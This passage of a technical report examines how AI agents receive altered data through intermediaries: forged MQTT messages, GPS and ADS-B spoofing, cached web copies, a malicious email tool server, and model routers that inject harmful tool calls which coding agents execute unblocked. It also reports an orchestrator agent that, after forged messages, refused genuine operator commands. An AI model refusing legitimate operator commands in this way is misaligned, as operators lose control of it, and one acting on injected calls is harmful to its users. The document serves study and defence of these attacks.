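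South Korea accounts for 435,986 of the hosts, and Censys reports that 429,084 of those allowed subscriptions, which is more than its figure for the whole world. Either at least one number is wrong or they come from different scans. In the United States, only 7,756 of 36,035 hosts allowed subscriptions. Censys also notes that permission to read a topic doesn't imply permission to write to it, so the survey doesn't show how many brokers would accept a forged reading.

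Other surveys have also found that protection is often missing. netidee's *The Hidden Weak Spot of the IoT* (2026) summarises tests of more than 337,000 public servers that use MQTT or one of two similar protocols. Of these, 9.44% exposed information that could enable privacy violations or attacks, and one MQTT server revealed personal details and health indicators from a health monitor. Only 0.16% of the servers using MQTT or XMPP (one of the other two protocols) had standard encryption.

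Ghazi Asgar and Reddy searched Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, for ten popular open-source projects. They found 1,221 exposed records for Home Assistant, a home automation platform, and 230 for a program that logs the location of Tesla cars. They calculated exposure rates of 6.85% for tracking software and 2.91% for home automation by dividing by the number of GitHub users who starred each project, so the rates don't measure the share of devices exposed. They argue convincingly that the rate is higher for tracking software because a phone or car has to reach its broker over the internet, while a thermostat can stay on the home network. All three surveys miss brokers reachable only from inside a home, which are probably the ones most home agents use.

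### Agents that act on forged messages

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on different models in a home with real lights, switches and motion sensors. The agents sent one another commands over MQTT. In 100 normal commands, every message correctly gave its sender, time and an identifying number. The researchers then tried four attacks: a message with no sender, one with a false sender, a replay of an old command, and a message sent directly to a safety topic. The broker accepted all four. The time from publishing a command to confirmed action averaged about 117 milliseconds, so a person would have no time to step in.

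The researchers used a default set-up without message signing, replay protection or topic rules, and did not test how much those would help. The results show how much the agents' normal, tidy records depended on every sender being honest.

After seeing the forged messages, the orchestrator agent began to treat all MQTT traffic as potentially hostile. It refused genuine commands from its operators, who had to confirm them through Telegram, a separate messaging app. Zhan, Li and colleagues observed this once, on one system, but it could plausibly happen elsewhere. The agent had no way to tell real messages from false ones, so it could only trust the whole channel or none of it. Both are dangerous for a glucose agent, which might ignore a real reading of 50 if it had learned to distrust the feed after a forged 200.

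Delays can be a problem even without an attacker. When the researchers cut the Wi-Fi on a phone running one of the agents, it took 35.7 seconds to reconnect by another route. During that time, nobody could send the agent commands or see its logs. The researchers think a phone that switched to a mobile network would reconnect faster.

A sensor reading may also gain authority when it is converted to text. *RIPA* (2026) examines robots in which a language model chooses the movements. A conventional program reduces 360 distance readings to a description of eight directions, and a second program inserts that description into the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions. The paper's attack publishes false scans ten times a second to override the real ones. The conversion program works as designed, but it turns the false distances into a statement about the robot's surroundings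 that the model has little reason to doubt.

### Checking events against other sensors

If an agent receives a message through a broker that the front door has opened, it can check whether the hallway sensor detected motion. This can help detect a single forged event or a faulty door sensor. It works less well if both messages come through the same broker, because someone who can write to one topic may be able to write to the other. The check would be more reliable if the hallway sensor had its own connection to the hub.

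Language models may be able to do some of this checking. The *SmartBench* (2026) benchmark measures how well they handle abnormal device states in a smart home, such as a motion sensor that has gone offline. A forged event, like a forged glucose reading, may be harder to spot than a fault because it can look normal.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind of attack. An agent tracks electricity demand, and a language model explains the agent's beliefs to people. For ten time steps, the researchers add 600 megawatts to every reading. The agent's average forecast error is normally 403 megawatts, so the false readings are only slightly outside its usual range, and a simple threshold would probably miss them. The test checks whether the explanations continue to describe normal operation while the agent's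 beliefs drift.

The same approach would work on glucose data. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice might change 120 mg/dL to 160 rather than 200. With the earlier target of 100 and sensitivity of 50, the correction formula would then give 1.2 units instead of 0.4.

### Broadcasts from aircraft, ships and small devices

Radio broadcasts don't need a broker. Many Bluetooth thermometers and tags send short packets called advertisements, which any receiver in range can read without pairing. An unencrypted advertisement contains a device address and some data, and another transmitter can copy both. Some manufacturers encrypt the data with a key that the owner enters, which makes forgery much harder.

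Aircraft determine their position by satellite navigation and broadcast it to air traffic control and other aircraft through a system called ADS-B. Volunteers with cheap receivers can pick up the same signals, and networks such as OpenSky combine them into public data. *Stone Soup* (2025) uses this data to test aircraft-tracking methods. Ships have a similar system, AIS, which is compulsory for passenger ships and vessels over 300 gross tons. Each AIS message gives the ship's identity number, position, speed and course. Companies collect these messages by satellite and ground station and sell the combined feed.

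| Feed | How a message identifies its sender | Sender authentication |
|---|---|---|
| MQTT | Topic, plus anything the publisher writes | Possibly a login at the broker; none that reaches the subscriber |
| Plain Bluetooth advertisement | Device address | None |
| ADS-B | Aircraft address | None |
| AIS | Ship identity number | None |
| Matter | Device credentials | Yes, but a copied key also passes |

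ADS-B has no authentication, so anyone with a suitable software-defined radio can report an aircraft that doesn't exist. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes how these "ghost" aircraft appear on a ground station's display, as well as attacks that replay a recorded signal or use a real aircraft's address. Ground stations can check a claimed position by comparing when the same signal reached several receivers. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) notes that this method locates aircraft less accurately than ADS-B but doesn't depend on the position in the message. Small drones broadcast a similar message, called Remote ID. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) estimates the transmitter's location from signal strength and compares it with the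 reported location.

These checks require measurements from the receivers. An agent that gets only a latitude and longitude from a flight-tracking service can't repeat the checks, so it has to rely on whatever checking the service did.

The volunteers' equipment can also introduce errors. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) reports that the clocks in volunteer receivers drift by different amounts. If two receivers with mismatched clocks pick up the same aircraft, the aircraft can seem to speed up suddenly even though every position it broadcast was right. The paper also describes aircraft whose reported positions jumped away from their tracks while the quality indicators in their messages stayed high, so an agent that filtered on those indicators would have kept the false positions.

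### False ship positions

In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. A ship's receiver then calculates a wrong position, and the ship's transponder broadcasts it. The position is wrong even though the message comes from the right ship and nobody has altered it in transit.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, measured how often this happens. They analysed AIS messages, mostly from a commercial satellite feed, sent by more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They counted a position as suspicious if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier movement predicted. They recorded an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's positions in a 30-minute window were suspicious. They then looked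 for places where many ships had episodes at once, since a faulty transponder or a dishonest crew would normally affect only one ship.

The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7% of the total. From these, they identified 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen matched incidents that others had documented. As a check, the researchers ran the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the median port.

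The counts are probably too low, because the method misses displacements under 5 km, short episodes and attacks on a single ship. They also depend on the definition. In the Gulf of Mexico hotspot, the strict rule flagged 13 vessels in the peak month, while a looser rule that counted any suspicious position flagged 1,196. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-stage method in *SeaSpoofFinder* and found recurrent patterns in places including the Baltic and Black Seas. They warn that data gaps and false jumps back to port can pass the filters in busy areas, and that AIS data alone cannot establish who was responsible.

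False positions reach the feeds that people buy and read. Raymaker and colleagues found most of their hotspots in a commercial product, and they reproduced two of them in public data from US and Danish authorities. Some spoofed ships appear to sail in near-perfect circles, which are easy to see on online maps. Others jump to a straight line many kilometres away. The container ship *MSC Antonia* showed this straight-line pattern before it ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. The researchers found the same pattern at the same location in data from that January.

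An agent that received only one ship's position would have trouble detecting any of this. It could notice an impossible jump if it also had the ship's recent track, and it could tell a local attack from a broken transponder if it had data from nearby ships. Language models can analyze such tracks. *AIS-LLM* (2025) predicts a ship's next 24 positions from its previous 18, with an average error of 0.43 nautical miles. It also flags anomalies, but this was tested on artificially generated cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than real spoofing.

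### The Paris weather sensor

On 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a sharp evening rise in temperature followed by a quick fall, DL News reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) describes an anonymous user of Polymarket, an online betting market, who won $21,398 by betting that the highest temperature in Paris on 15 April would be 22 °C. Betting on Paris temperatures on those two days was more than double the usual volume for that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

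Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data, inspected the station and filed a police complaint about tampering. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings" about one of its instruments. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, CNN) also confirms the complaint. Online forum users suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but Michigan Public (2026) reported in late April that the authorities were still investigating. The weather service has therefore concluded that tampering occurred, but no court has ruled on it.

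If someone did heat the sensor, it correctly measured the warm air around it. A signature from Météo-France would have been valid and the timestamp correct. A check comparing a relay's input with its output would have found no difference.

The evidence came from outside the chain. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, another sensor in Paris did not show the same spike, and technicians could examine the equipment. An agent could have compared the reading with one from a second station and considered that people had money at stake on this one reading, but it could not have inspected the instrument.

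A glucose reading can be wrong at the origin in much the same way, even on the fingerstick test used to check the sensor. Fruit juice on a finger can raise the result well above the true blood glucose, even when the meter is working correctly. Someone who gets an unexpected reading of 200 mg/dL should wash and dry their hands and test again before taking insulin.

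## Scraped web pages, tool servers and model routers

An agent that advises on insulin may need facts from the web as well as sensor readings. Suppose the user whose glucose is 200 mg/dL asks how much insulin to take for a cereal bar. The agent searches the web and reports 20 grams of carbohydrate, but the manufacturer has changed the recipe and now lists 30 on its own page. At the earlier ratio of 1 unit per 10 grams, the user would take 1 unit too few. The old figure could have come from any of several programs between the manufacturer's page and the agent. Tool servers and model routers can also introduce errors, because they handle the agent's requests and the replies.

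### From a web page to an answer

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, may not get the page a person would see. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* that some sites give unwelcome bots an error, a CAPTCHA or a decoy page. Even if it gets the real page, a crawler that keeps only text would miss a carbohydrate figure in a photo of the label.

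A search engine then adds the text to its index. It updates the index periodically, so an entry from before the recipe change still has 20 grams. A chatbot can also fetch the page live while it answers, which gives newer information. Search engines and chatbot companies keep caches, or stored copies, which can outlast the page.

Some AI companies get web pages from scraping companies, which may not take them from the original site. *Third-party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies* (Waugh, 2025) cites a report that AI bots got around paywalls by reading the same stories on other publishers' sites, scraper sites and internet archives. For the cereal bar, a scraping company might supply a shop's page instead of the original, and that page could describe a different size or another country's recipe.

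Finally, a model summarises what it has received. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes rounded numbers. A summary can also drop the date of the page or the words "per 100 g". The agent might then receive "20 g of carbohydrate" with a link to the manufacturer's page, even though the linked page lists 30 g.

### Tracing chatbots with marker text

Companies disclose little about which of these routes their chatbots use, but Seiden and colleagues found a way to test it from outside. They bought 20 web domains and put a site about an invented person or company on each. Each site included ten details, such as a home town or number of customers, that the server changed for each visitor. If one crawler read that an artist came from New York and another read Los Angeles, a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had probably used the second crawler's copy.

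The researchers identified each visitor by the name its software gave and the network it came from. On average, each site had 592 different visitors. The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months, and then questioned 22 chatbots about each site in March and April 2026. They followed up by asking whether the chatbot had found other versions of the site and whether its information was up to date. To link a chatbot to a crawler, they required at least two matching values. Each value came from a pool of at least 1,000, so the probability of one match occurring by chance was about one in a thousand, and of two, about one in a million.

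The method worked for 18 of the chatbots. The other four, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, returned nothing from the sites. Some results were expected, such as ChatGPT repeating text that the server had given to OpenAI's declared search crawler.

Seiden and colleagues report that 10 of the 18 chatbots repeated text that the server had given only to a search engine's crawler, although their table lists 11. Two of these, Gemini and Copilot, belong to the companies that run the search engines they used. Claude's use of Brave was already public, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of Google's copy was not. The visits came from Google's own network, so the researchers concluded that these chatbots were reading search results rather than sending crawlers under Google's name. The cereal bar's manufacturer might therefore find no visit from Perplexity in its logs, even if Perplexity was quoting its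 page.

Six chatbots used text fetched by visitors that looked like ordinary web browsers. Kimi was the most extreme case, using values fetched by eight kinds of browser or app and by Google's crawler. A site that wanted to give AI systems a dated, machine-readable version of its facts would not recognise a visitor that looked like a browser, and would presumably send it the normal page.

To test for cached copies, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file to the other ten, asking all bots to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups. Excluding ambiguous matches, answers about the offline sites contained 461 marker values after one week, 280 after two, and 707 two weeks after the sites returned. Cached copies therefore seem to disappear gradually after a site goes offline, but they can last for at least two weeks. The robots.txt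 file made less difference, with 739 and 652 values during the block and 790 two weeks after it ended. Duck.ai stopped returning content from both groups and resumed when the sites were open again.

A chatbot may not detect that its copy of a web page is old or that other versions exist. In a sample conversation, ChatGPT reported that it had found no variant websites and that its information was the most up to date available, although the server had given every visitor a different version. An agent's claim that information from the web is current is therefore weak evidence unless the agent can give the page's retrieval time.

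The study used only 20 sites, and the researchers sent all their questions from one US university. They invented the people and companies, so a chatbot could not check a wrong value against another page. For a real cereal bar, a chatbot might find several pages and detect conflicting values.

### Companies that scrape for others

The security firm Human set up decoy websites and tried to get AI models to visit them. According to Waugh, the models never visited the sites but could still answer questions about their content. The firm's logs showed signs of popular scraping services, and its researchers inferred that AI companies probably outsource their scraping, though they described the results as preliminary. The marker-text study suggests that the chatbots could instead have read a search engine's copy of the pages.

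Disputes between publishers and AI companies concern the same routes. Wired found that Perplexity could reconstruct a Wired article even though the site's robots.txt file barred Perplexity. By July 2025, when Waugh wrote, Perplexity had changed its policy to say that it respects such files and uses only outside companies that do too. Seiden and colleagues also cite an October 2025 news report on a lawsuit in which Reddit accuses Perplexity of taking Reddit's data from Google's results. The marker-text study doesn't confirm Reddit's specific claims, but it did find Google's copies in Perplexity's answers.

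Publishers' defences against scraping can add intermediaries between a source and an agent. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare announced that it would block AI scrapers by default unless they had permission or paid. If the manufacturer's site blocks an agent, the agent may use a search engine's copy or an archive instead, which is more likely to be out of date. Cloudflare says that outside crawlers blur responsibility and make it harder for site owners to know who is reading their work. They also make it harder for an agent to know who supplied its copy.

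### Community-built tool servers

A tool server has more control over data than a scraper does, because it can act as well as read. The glucose server described earlier has the user's password and writes the text that the agent sees. A few changed lines of code could add 80 to every reading or send each one to a stranger, and the agent would still get a normal-looking reply.

In a similar case, a developer published a server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send emails through the email service Postmark. Postmark, which had no part in the server, says that the developer "built trust over 15 versions" and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly blind-copied users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also says that the package turned malicious in that version. According to The Stack's *Postmark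 MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*, the server otherwise worked as intended. Recipients still got their emails, so neither the agent nor the user had an obvious reason to suspect anything.

The developer deleted the package after Koi, the company that discovered the problem, contacted them. Deletion doesn't remove copies already installed, and Postmark told users to remove theirs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. The case confirms that a server can copy data, but it isn't an example of one altering data. Alteration might be harder to discover because it leaves no stray messages to an outside address.

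Unofficial servers are common, though popular official ones account for much of the use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) analysed 177,000 tools and found that official servers provided 8,469 of them, or about 5%, but had 45 million of the 78 million downloads, leaving about 42% for unofficial servers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems may download the same package many times. The paper counts a server as official if a registered company published it, even if that company does not own the data. Microsoft's official web-browsing server, for example, reads other people's sites. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* notes that some of the most popular servers are unofficial, including one for the 3D program Blender.

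It is often hard to know who is behind a server. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* found that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner did not match any organisation verified by the code-hosting site GitHub. Island sells security software, but it calls this verification a weak proxy because GitHub confirms only that an organisation controls its web domain.

Users can at least inspect the code of many servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) surveyed tool-server directories and found that, in four of them, 99% of the servers had public code on GitHub. But *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) counted 3,007 servers in the official MCP registry, 16% of the total, that offered a remote address but no released package or link to source code. Someone who connects to one of these can examine only what it returns.

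Inspecting a server may also offer little assurance once it has been updated. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry as of August 2026. Of those with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised to agents, and 40.6% had done so silently. Most of these changes were probably ordinary improvements. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and the protocol doesn't alert people who already use the server. This count doesn't distinguish servers whose owners changed hosting providers from servers that passed to a stranger.

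### What a model router can see

A model router accepts the agent's request, chooses an account with the company that runs the model, forwards the request and returns the answer. People use routers to reach many models with one key, to pay less, or to get models that are unavailable in their region.

As with an MQTT broker, encryption does not stop a router from reading the traffic, because one encrypted connection ends at the router and another begins. Each request normally contains the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. A router could therefore change the glucose reading from 200 to 300 before it reaches the model, or change the model's recommended dose on the way back. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the agent cannot tell from outside whether a reply is exactly what the provider sent. The paper proposes running routers inside sealed hardware.

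### Tests of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. A blog post based on the full paper, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm a bad command can do. They executed every tool call that came back and monitored the sandbox for unexpected connections and file changes. They also sent cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key through the routers as bait.

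| What the researchers found | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Planted cloud credentials later in use | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Planted cryptocurrency wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

The study counted a router as injecting only if it turned a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. A router that changed a number in an ordinary answer would not have counted, so the study didn't measure how often routers alter data such as a glucose reading.

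These rates don't describe routers in general, because the researchers did not draw a random sample and most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the paper, describes the sampled part of the market as the most likely to have problems. The study found one case among only 28 paid routers, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

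The count could also be too low. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and another misbehaved only in sessions where the agent ran commands without asking and the project used one of two programming languages. The researchers acknowledge that other routers may have had conditions their tests never met. For the same reason, a user who sees nothing wrong in ten requests has little evidence that later requests will be safe.

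The credential results are harder to interpret because they show that someone used a credential after it passed through a router, but not who. A router may forward traffic to a second router, which forwards it to a third, and any of them could have taken the credential. The user chooses only the first router and can't see the others.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed how such chains form by setting up weakly protected routers as decoys. Other people's services began to send traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval. The users had presumably never heard of the decoys. A person could choose an honest router and still have their traffic pass through a malicious one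 further along.

### Different answers and unexplained charges

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious code but several other problems. The researchers tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers asked each service 25 difficult questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official source. They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

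In the first round, seven of the ten cheap services and two of the others differed from the official model. The difference between the two price groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some gaps were large; through one cheap service, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official route. Six services differed in both rounds.

Substituting a cheaper model for the advertised one would explain such gaps, but so would adding instructions or changing settings. One service that charged the official price did well in the first round, then fell about 25 percentage points behind for GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and at other times answered the same question correctly, as it might if an older model handled some of the requests. For the user with diabetes, the model could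 receive the glucose reading intact and still interpret it less well.

The test can miss a substitute that resembles the real model. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family. The test detected the substitution in only 4% of cases when Luna supplied 25% of the answers, and in 78% when it supplied half.

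Four services returned a total of 30 tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, and 24 of them came from one service. The calls named a placeholder tool that did nothing, and the researchers executed none of them. No such calls appeared in the second round. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official source did for the same request. Either hidden instructions added by the service or a different way of counting tokens would explain this. The researchers could check the balance at only one of the five, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens.

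Wu and colleagues found no injected code in 3,332 responses to coding and set-up requests. This is consistent with the earlier study, because if 9 in 428 routers were malicious, a random group of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sampled differently, choosing services with English-language sites that took cards or PayPal. They sent single harmless requests with no credentials to steal, which would not have triggered a router set to attack only during long, unsupervised coding sessions.

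### What coding agents then execute

A changed reply does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues tested in July 2026 whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would do so. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls that would, for example, leak private data, install a harmful package or add a bug. A router they controlled inserted one call into each run. Each setting had 1,200 runs across three real programming tasks.

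The router altered replies in four ways. The crudest replaced the model's entire reply. The second added a malicious call to the genuine reply, and the third also rewrote the explanation to match. The fourth generated a new reply that blended the genuine answer with the malicious one. None of the agents blocked a call in any of the four cases.

More cautious settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed only to read files, but it relied on an instruction to the model, so a call the router inserted after the model had replied could still run. Some agents ask a second model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions. That person might have caught the cruder changes, so the results apply only to automated settings.

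The user might not notice afterwards either. With Claude Code and four different models, the crudest alteration lowered the task success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In most cases where the agent would have fixed the original bug, it still fixed it and also carried out the malicious action.

Fu and colleagues then tried two defences on Claude Code. A list of approved web domains and software packages stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls. A separate model that reviewed each call over a direct connection to its provider stopped between 39% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Between 9% and 53% of the calls these reviewers blocked were legitimate. The reviewers were not the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

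Liu and colleagues had reported a much better result for a similar list, which blocked every malicious sample in their own synthetic test. The gap is probably due to the samples, because all of theirs fetched something from an unapproved site or installed an unapproved package, whereas many of Fu and colleagues' calls edited a local file or added a bug, which involves neither. The list stopped nothing in Liu and colleagues' study when an attacker used an approved site. They also tested a log of all traffic, which can help an investigation but doesn't prevent an attack. Neither a list nor a log would stop a router from changing "1 unit" to "2 units" in a dosing answer.

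### Who can alter what

The four kinds of intermediary differ mainly in how much of the agent's work passes through them.

| Who | What they can read | What they can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Page's author | Visits to the page | The page, possibly with a different version for each visitor |
| Scraper or search engine | The pages it fetches and the requests it receives | Its copy of any page it supplies |
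| Tool server | Requests to its tools and any passwords the user gives it | The data it returns and the actions it performs |
| Model router | The whole conversation with the model, including tool results | Anything sent to or from the model, including tool calls |

In the cereal bar example, the manufacturer can change the carbohydrate figure for everyone who reads its page. A scraper can change it only for its own customers, but it can also alter any other page they request. The glucose server can change the reading of 200 but not the carbohydrate figure. A router can change both numbers and the dose that the model calculates from them.

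The first three can gain more influence over the model by hiding instructions in what they supply. Labels on untrusted data are meant to limit this. A router can rewrite the model's reply directly, so it doesn't need hidden instructions.

A user can detect some of these changes by going around the intermediary. The manufacturer's page would show that the scraper's figure of 20 grams was old, and the Dexcom app would show that the tool server had changed a reading. If a router changed only the final dose, both numbers would look right, and the user would have to redo the calculation or ask the model the same question through a direct connection.

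## Checking a relayed value: signatures, freshness and plausibility

A user can catch many altered readings by checking the original source directly, but few people will do that for every number an agent fetches. Software can automate some checks. Cryptographic checks can show whether the data has changed since a known party signed it. Plausibility checks test the number itself, for example whether a sensor could have produced it.

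### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a secure function such as SHA-256, changing "200" to "201" gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A hash on its own doesn't protect against a dishonest relay, which could change the data, calculate a new hash and send both.

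A sender computes a message authentication code (MAC) from the message and a secret key it shares with the receiver. A relay without the key can't produce a valid code for a changed reading, but the receiver can, because the same key is used to create and check codes. *RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the internet standard for signing web messages, warns that an attacker who compromises the verifier can impersonate the signer. If a glucose sensor shared its key with a tool server, the server could forge readings.

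A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check signatures but not create them. The verifier still has to know whose public key it is using, because an attacker could sign a false 200 with their own key and the signature would be mathematically valid.

### Encryption protects one connection at a time

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS detects changes to data in transit, but only between the two ends of a single connection. A tool server, like a model router, decrypts the data it receives on one connection before sending it over another. If the server changes a value from 200 to 300 in between, TLS will not detect the change, even if both connections are secure.

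The tool server also cannot prove to the agent what it received from Dexcom. Little, Roche and Varia (2026) point out in *Ticket to Hide* that the guarantee TLS gives a client is "not transferable" to anyone else. The two ends of a TLS connection share secret keys, as with a MAC, so the client (here, the tool server) could forge a convincing transcript.

### A signature made at the sensor

The Share records that pydexcom downloads have no signature field. If the sensor did sign every reading before sending it, a signed record might contain the sensor's identity, a reading number, the time, the value 200 and the unit mg/dL. The agent could then verify the record without trusting any of the unofficial relays that had copied it, however many there were.

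The signature check fails when a relay converts 200 mg/dL to 11.1 mmol/L, because the signed data has changed even though the glucose level is the same. It also fails when xDrip smooths a 209 to 200. The agent can't tell a legitimate conversion from a forgery by the failed check alone. Backman and colleagues warn that if signature checks fail constantly, developers may turn them off to get their systems working again.

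A signature that covers too little of the data is also dangerous. If it covers the number but not the unit, a relay can change "mg/dL" to "mmol/L" and the signature check will still pass.

The simplest remedy is for the relay to send the signed original along with the converted value. The agent verifies the signature on the original, divides 200 by 18 and confirms that the result is 11.1. It needs the original because rounding can give different readings the same converted value. For example, 201 and 202 mg/dL both become 11.2 mmol/L. Smoothing is harder to check, since the agent would need several earlier readings and the smoothing formula.

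Alternatively, each relay could sign a statement of what it received and sent. xDrip's statement would show that it received 209 and sent 200, which would help someone trace an error. But a dishonest relay could sign a false statement that it had received 300, so the agent has to either trust every relay in the chain or check the sensor's signature as well.

A relay could also prove that it converted the value correctly. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a document about the agent lists the hash of each program that extracts values from a server's reply. Anyone with an authenticated copy of the reply can run the same program and compare the results. If the reply must stay secret, a cryptographic proof can show that the program ran correctly without revealing its input, but Grigor and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times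 as much work as running the program normally. Sending the original is much easier for a unit conversion.

### How email dealt with the same problem

Broken signatures have been a problem in email for years. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a sender's domain sign a message, but a mailing list breaks that signature when it adds a footer or a subject tag, even if its subscribers want those changes. Another check, SPF, tests whether the delivering server is one that the sender's domain has published as authorized, and it fails because the mailing list's server is not among them. Receivers that follow DMARC, a policy system based on these two checks, may then treat a genuine message as unauthenticated.

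The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), an experimental standard from 2019, was meant to fix this. A mailing list that uses ARC checks the message when it arrives, records the results, makes its changes and signs the record. The final receiver can then see that the original signature was valid before the list changed the message.

*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) explains why ARC fell short. A receiver could verify that a mailing list had signed its record but still had to decide whether to believe the list, a lesson Adams and Levine summarise as "Signatures Are Not Trust". Making that decision required a reputation system covering a huge and changing set of forwarders, and nobody built one that worked across the internet. Early adopters kept lists of approved intermediaries instead. ARC also recorded that a message had changed, but not how. It worked best inside single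 organisations, whose servers already trusted one another.

The proposal to reclassify ARC as historic and discourage further use has been contentious. Seth Blank (2026) argued to the working group that retiring a standard "clearly in use and valuable" would be a mistake, then became more comfortable with the idea, according to a message of 1 February that Brotman (2026) quotes. Despite its title, Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), a post from an email security company, says that ARC was still experimental as of 22 November. The group's chair had proposed dropping the draft and returning to the question when DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM, is finished.

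*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) requires relays to document their changes in a "recipe", a set of instructions for undoing them. If a mailing list adds a footer to a ten-line message, its recipe is to copy lines 1 to 10. The receiver follows the recipe, checks the original signature on the result, and can see exactly what the list added. A relay may instead declare that it can't restore the earlier text, and the receiver then has to decide whether to trust that relay. The draft of 1 November 2026 is not yet a standard.

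The same idea would suit glucose relays. xDrip could send a smoothed reading of 200 with a recipe that restores the sensor's original 209 and its signature. Using the earlier target and sensitivity, the agent could calculate that smoothing had lowered the dose slightly, from 2.18 units to 2. The agent could not tell from the recipe which value was closer to the true glucose.

### Signed web messages

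RFC 9421 defines a way to sign HTTP messages. HTTP allows intermediaries to alter messages in many harmless ways, so the signer chooses which parts to cover. A signature can remain valid when a relay reorders header fields, adds a routing field or converts the message to a newer version of HTTP. It may fail if a relay rewrites a covered field in a slightly different form.

Under the standard, the signer signs a message's content indirectly, by putting a hash of it in a header field named Content-Digest and signing that field. The verifier has to check both the signature and the hash. If it checked only the signature, a relay could change a 200 in the content to 300, leave the header alone and pass the check.

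Compression can also prevent this check, because Content-Digest is a hash of the content as the server encoded it. Some software decodes a message before passing it to the application, which then lacks the bytes it needs to check the hash. *HTTP Unencoded Digest* (Pardue and West, 2026) defines a hash of the unencoded content instead, and the IESG (2026), which approves internet standards, approved it in June. If an intermediary converted the value to other units, neither hash would match.

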